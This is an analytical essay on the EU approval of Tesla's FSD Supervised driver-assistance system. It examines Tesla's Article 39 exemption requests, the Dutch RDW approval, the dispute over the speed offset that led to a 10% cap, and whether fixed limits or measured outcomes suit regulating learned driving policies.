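In the European Union, an authority has to approve a driving system before anyone can use it on the road. UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for Level 2 systems, and Tesla's FSD doesn't meet all of them. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. According to *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation for the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible and show with test results that it provides at least as much safety as the requirements it would be exempt from.

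Tesla argues that FSD is incompatible with deterministic rules because its trajectory comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization". Gouweleeuw and Mostert partly agree, noting that end-to-end systems "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits".

Tesla's argument is only partly convincing. A safety filter can hold a policy to a fixed limit however the policy chooses its trajectories, and a maximum speed is one of the easiest limits to enforce, because the software only has to reduce commands that exceed it. The European version of FSD already had such a limit on Finnish motorways, where it could not exceed 120 km/h, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026). The argument is more convincing for rules about when and why a car may begin a manoeuvre, since an end-to-end network may not make that decision in a separate step.

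Tesla asked for five exemptions:

| Requested exemption | Evidence aimed at this request |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, if the car can monitor the driver visually | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manual driving |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres even if the car has detected an inattentive driver or is warning one | A warning came in the 7 seconds before 2.5% of lane changes |
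| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55 to 75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² than in manual driving |
| Raise its maximum speed above the detected speed limit in certain cases | Comparison with the speed of surrounding traffic |

The third request would let the car change lanes when its own monitoring suggests that the driver isn't watching, even though Tesla's safety case relies on the driver to catch mistakes. The 2.5% figure comes from 513 million lane changes in North America, so almost 13 million of them followed a warning. Tesla replies that drivers are usually attentive and that lane changes with FSD are safer overall. A comparison of collision rates for those 13 million lane changes alone would have been more relevant.

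Tesla's evidence on sideways acceleration supports both sides. If FSD rarely reaches 3 m/s², a hard limit at that value would rarely interfere with it. The limit still allows about 28 km/h on a roundabout with a 20-metre radius. But it could matter in an emergency, because the earlier example of swerving 2 metres in one second required 4 m/s². That is a good reason to exempt emergencies, but a weak reason to let the car exceed the limit in ordinary bends.

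### Does matching the traffic show that a speed is safe?

To support the fifth request, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from its European engineering fleet when a function called "vision max speed" had raised the car's maximum speed and the car was exceeding the speed limit its software had determined. Tesla excluded those in which the car or the surrounding traffic was travelling below 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 98% of these, the car was at or below the median speed of vehicles travelling in the same direction. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

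Some of this agreement is almost inevitable. A car can't drive faster than the car ahead in its lane for long without hitting it. Tesla required only one other vehicle to be present, and with only one, the median is that vehicle's speed. The selection also leaves out empty roads, where no traffic holds the car back.

The result would be more reassuring if the software had usually misread the speed limit. Tesla says the function corrects such errors, and Traficom similarly describes the European version as a "contextual" speed for when the detected limit is uncertain or wrong. If a car reads 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 80, keeping up with traffic at 78 is lawful and probably safer than obstructing it. But if the real limit is 50, the same behaviour means speeding with everyone else. Tesla doesn't separate these cases, although its engineers could have checked each moment against the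 road signs. The wording of its request also goes beyond correcting misread signs, since it refers to the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic.

Matching the speed of traffic reduces one risk, because a much slower car forces others to brake or overtake. It doesn't protect pedestrians, because a speeding car needs the same distance to stop whether or not other cars are speeding too. Tesla's study compared speeds, not crashes, so it can't show which effect is larger.

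Contextual speed could also help preserve speeding. Suppose 100 cars on a road with a 50 km/h limit average 58 km/h. If cars that drive at the limit replace half of them, the average falls to 54. If the replacements match the traffic instead, it stays at 58.

### The Dutch approval

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, after examining it for more than 18 months. The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over at once. RDW also warned that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. Tesla's American crash figures are therefore limited evidence about the European version.

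Six days later, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence that the system makes cars safer than compulsory features such as emergency braking already do. It also asked how the car would detect a driver holding a phone, whether RDW had tested at night and in other countries, how RDW had assessed over-reliance after weeks or months of use, and whether it had considered NHTSA's two investigations of FSD.

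In June, researchers quoted by Reuters described the safety statistics Tesla had given to RDW as misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Two days later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied Tesla had misled it.

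RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the regulator's case. RDW did more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without FSD, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. It also made Tesla report every month instead of every year. These measures go well beyond accepting a manufacturer's figures, and they answer ETSC's question about monitoring. But RDW did not publish the underlying results, citing commercial confidentiality, and the explanation doesn't mention NHTSA's investigations.

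RDW also made its main claim more modest. In April, it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only the weaker claim.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Even if "relevant" covers every serious crash, the true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres. At the earlier German estimate of one death per 250 million kilometres, ordinary drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.1 deaths in 24 million kilometres.

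### From 50% over the limit to 10%

The most disputed function was Speed Offset. Unlike contextual speed, which the software decides, Speed Offset lets the driver choose in advance how far the car may exceed the detected limit. The approved version allowed up to 50%. None of the five exemptions in Tesla's summary mentions Speed Offset.

Traficom reported two justifications for the offset. The car might misread a limit and travel too slowly, and a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom noted that the setting also allows intentional speeding, which it expected to be common because speeding is common in Finland. It was also concerned that drivers without their hands on the wheel need an extra step to take over, possibly while the wheel is turning. If that step takes half a second, a car at 75 km/h travels another 10 metres.

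Tesla says the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. An Estonian official gave Claims Journal a similar reason for approving FSD despite concerns about speeding. Putting the driver in control settles who is legally responsible without making the car stop any sooner.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h can just stop before reaching a child, with a response time of one second and braking at 8 m/s². Under the same assumptions, a car going 10% faster, at 55 km/h, would hit the child at about 29 km/h. A car going 50% faster, at 75 km/h, would hit the child at about 68 km/h, because it would cover most of the distance before its brakes came on.

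In a letter dated 30 April, Sweden's transport administration recommended that the EU reject the system unless Tesla removed the ability to set speeds above the limit, as GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026) reports. Other countries accepted the Dutch approval with little testing of their own. In Belgium, the minister Annick De Ridder considered a 5,000-kilometre test with one car sufficient, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). A trouble-free test of that length can't rule out an average of one serious failure every 1,700 kilometres.

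In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU to reject both speed functions. The functions are in tension with an EU regulation that requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit.

As a compromise, Germany's transport ministry then agreed to support EU approval with a cap of 10%, accepting that small excesses can help traffic flow, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. RDW approved the lower cap at Tesla's request on 3 November, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts and that other speed functions are off by default. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

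The change weakens the argument that an end-to-end system can't work with fixed limits. Tesla reduced the maximum offset by four-fifths through a software update, and RDW found no harm to the car's performance and didn't need to amend the approval.

Finland recognised the Dutch approval nine days later, according to Vimal's *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (2026). By late November, 12 of the 27 member states were in favour, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). That headline is slightly misleading, because approval needs at least 15 states, and those states must also contain 65% of the EU's population.

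The states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the meeting had already been moved twice. If the vote succeeds, the European Commission must also begin changing the general rules to accommodate the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* therefore objects that a closed committee is in effect making policy for the whole industry while deciding on one product.

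### What the law fixes

UN Regulation 171 mainly limits what a Level 2 car may do without its driver. Tesla has exemptions from its rules on keeping hands on the wheel, manoeuvres that the car starts itself, inattentive drivers, sideways acceleration and automatic increases above the speed limit. Further amendments will permit more hands-off driving, but ETSC believes that FSD goes beyond what even those allow.

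UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems, which let the driver stop watching the road on a motorway but require them to take over when asked. It sets numerical limits that an inspector can test directly. At 60 km/h, for instance, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop. Later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, so even hard legal limits can be loosened considerably.

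The proposed UN global rules for automated driving, which would cover driverless cars, rely less on such numbers. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) describes the January 2026 draft as a move from prescribing hardware to requiring outcomes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the accompanying guidance covers how a car performs in normal, critical and failure situations. It also covers the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after the car is on the road.

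The United States has no equivalent approval step. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Those standards cover emergency braking but don't set a minimum following distance or limit how assertive a driving policy can be. NHTSA therefore relies mainly on recalls, as in the rolling-stop case.

California requires permits for driverless cars. To deploy them, a company must certify that they are designed to obey traffic law, except when breaking a rule is necessary to make people safer. The exception makes sense for a car that crosses a line to avoid a child, but it is harder to apply to Waymo's practice of crossing a double yellow line to pass a parked truck, which may mainly help traffic flow. Level 2 systems such as FSD don't need these permits, because a person is driving.

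None of these rules explicitly requires a separate safety layer that can override a learned policy. A developer might build one for its safety case, since an assessor can ask what happens when the policy is wrong. But the developer could instead point to redundant sensors or, at Level 2, the driver. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the "primary means of risk management" in Tesla's system.

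### Fixed limits or measured outcomes?

Tesla recorded no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 test situations on fixed routes in six European cities. But the safety driver had to intervene at 191 of 2,707 stop signs (about one in 14) and 846 of 34,024 traffic lights (about one in 40). Tesla counted a failure whenever the driver judged it necessary to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The system and its driver together did very well when judged by outcomes, but the software alone would fail a rule that cars must always stop.

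Outcome-based approval has advantages because a regulator can't anticipate every manoeuvre, and a rule written for older technology may forbid a safer manoeuvre. RDW notes that Ford also needed an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways. Fixed limits can also encourage manufacturers to build vehicles that pass a particular test but don't drive well elsewhere.

However, judging safety by outcomes requires a lot of data. Tesla's engineering fleet drove about a million miles in Europe with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD. The true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, while one of Tesla's tables puts the rate for manual driving in Europe between 0.5 and 1.9, depending on the type of road. The fleet also had trained drivers ready to intervene, and its results apply only to the software versions tested.

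An overall result can also hide the effect of a particular exemption. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, an attentive assistance system would have 60, and letting it speed adds 20. With 80 crashes, the system still looks safer than human drivers, although the permission to speed has made it worse. Article 39 addresses this in principle by requiring safety equivalent to each rule the manufacturer wants to avoid, and RDW says it assesses exemptions individually. For speed, though, Tesla's only study specifically of the exemption was the comparison with surrounding traffic.

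It seems best to set fixed limits on the few quantities that are easy to measure and directly affect the severity of a crash, above all speed, and to judge complicated behaviour such as merging by its outcomes. The 10% cap is a compromise of this kind, although the number was negotiated and not based on a published analysis of injuries.

### Preventing quiet loosening

People can argue publicly about a 50% offset because the number appears in a menu. Most limits are values in the software that a company could relax without outsiders noticing. Engineers can make this harder in several ways.

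First, developers can lock the parameters by keeping the safety envelope's values in a separate, digitally signed file and having the car disable self-driving if the signature doesn't match. Neither the driver's menu nor the software that trains the policy can then change the values.

Driving profiles should act only inside that envelope. If the envelope requires a gap of 1.4 seconds, the car should use the longer of that gap and the profile's. It would then keep a gap of 2.5 seconds under a cautious profile set to 2.5, but 1.4 seconds under an assertive profile set to 1.1. The assertive profile still leaves less room for error, so developers have to test the whole system in its most assertive setting. They should also record which profile was active in every incident.

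Change control means nobody can alter a limit without a recorded reason, new tests and approval from someone who isn't responsible for making the car faster or smoother. For systems with Article 39 exemptions, Gouweleeuw and Mostert include an assessment of how each software update affects those exemptions. This should apply if Tesla wants to raise its offset again.

Intervention counts alone are a poor guide to whether a change is safe. If interventions halve after a new release, the driving policy may have improved or the safety layer may have become more permissive. Developers can separate these effects by feeding the same recorded proposals to the old and new safety layers. If the old layer intervenes 100 times and the new one 60 times, the difference comes entirely from the layer, and engineers can examine the 40 proposals that now get through.

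Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates shortens the minimum gap by 3%, every change may be judged insignificant, but the final gap is 26% shorter than the original. Each release therefore needs to be compared with the version the regulator first approved as well as with the one before it.

These safeguards work against accidental or unnoticed changes. They wouldn't have stopped the rolling-stop feature, which Tesla designed deliberately, with written conditions and a description in the menu. Preventing that kind of change requires someone outside the company who has the authority to refuse it.
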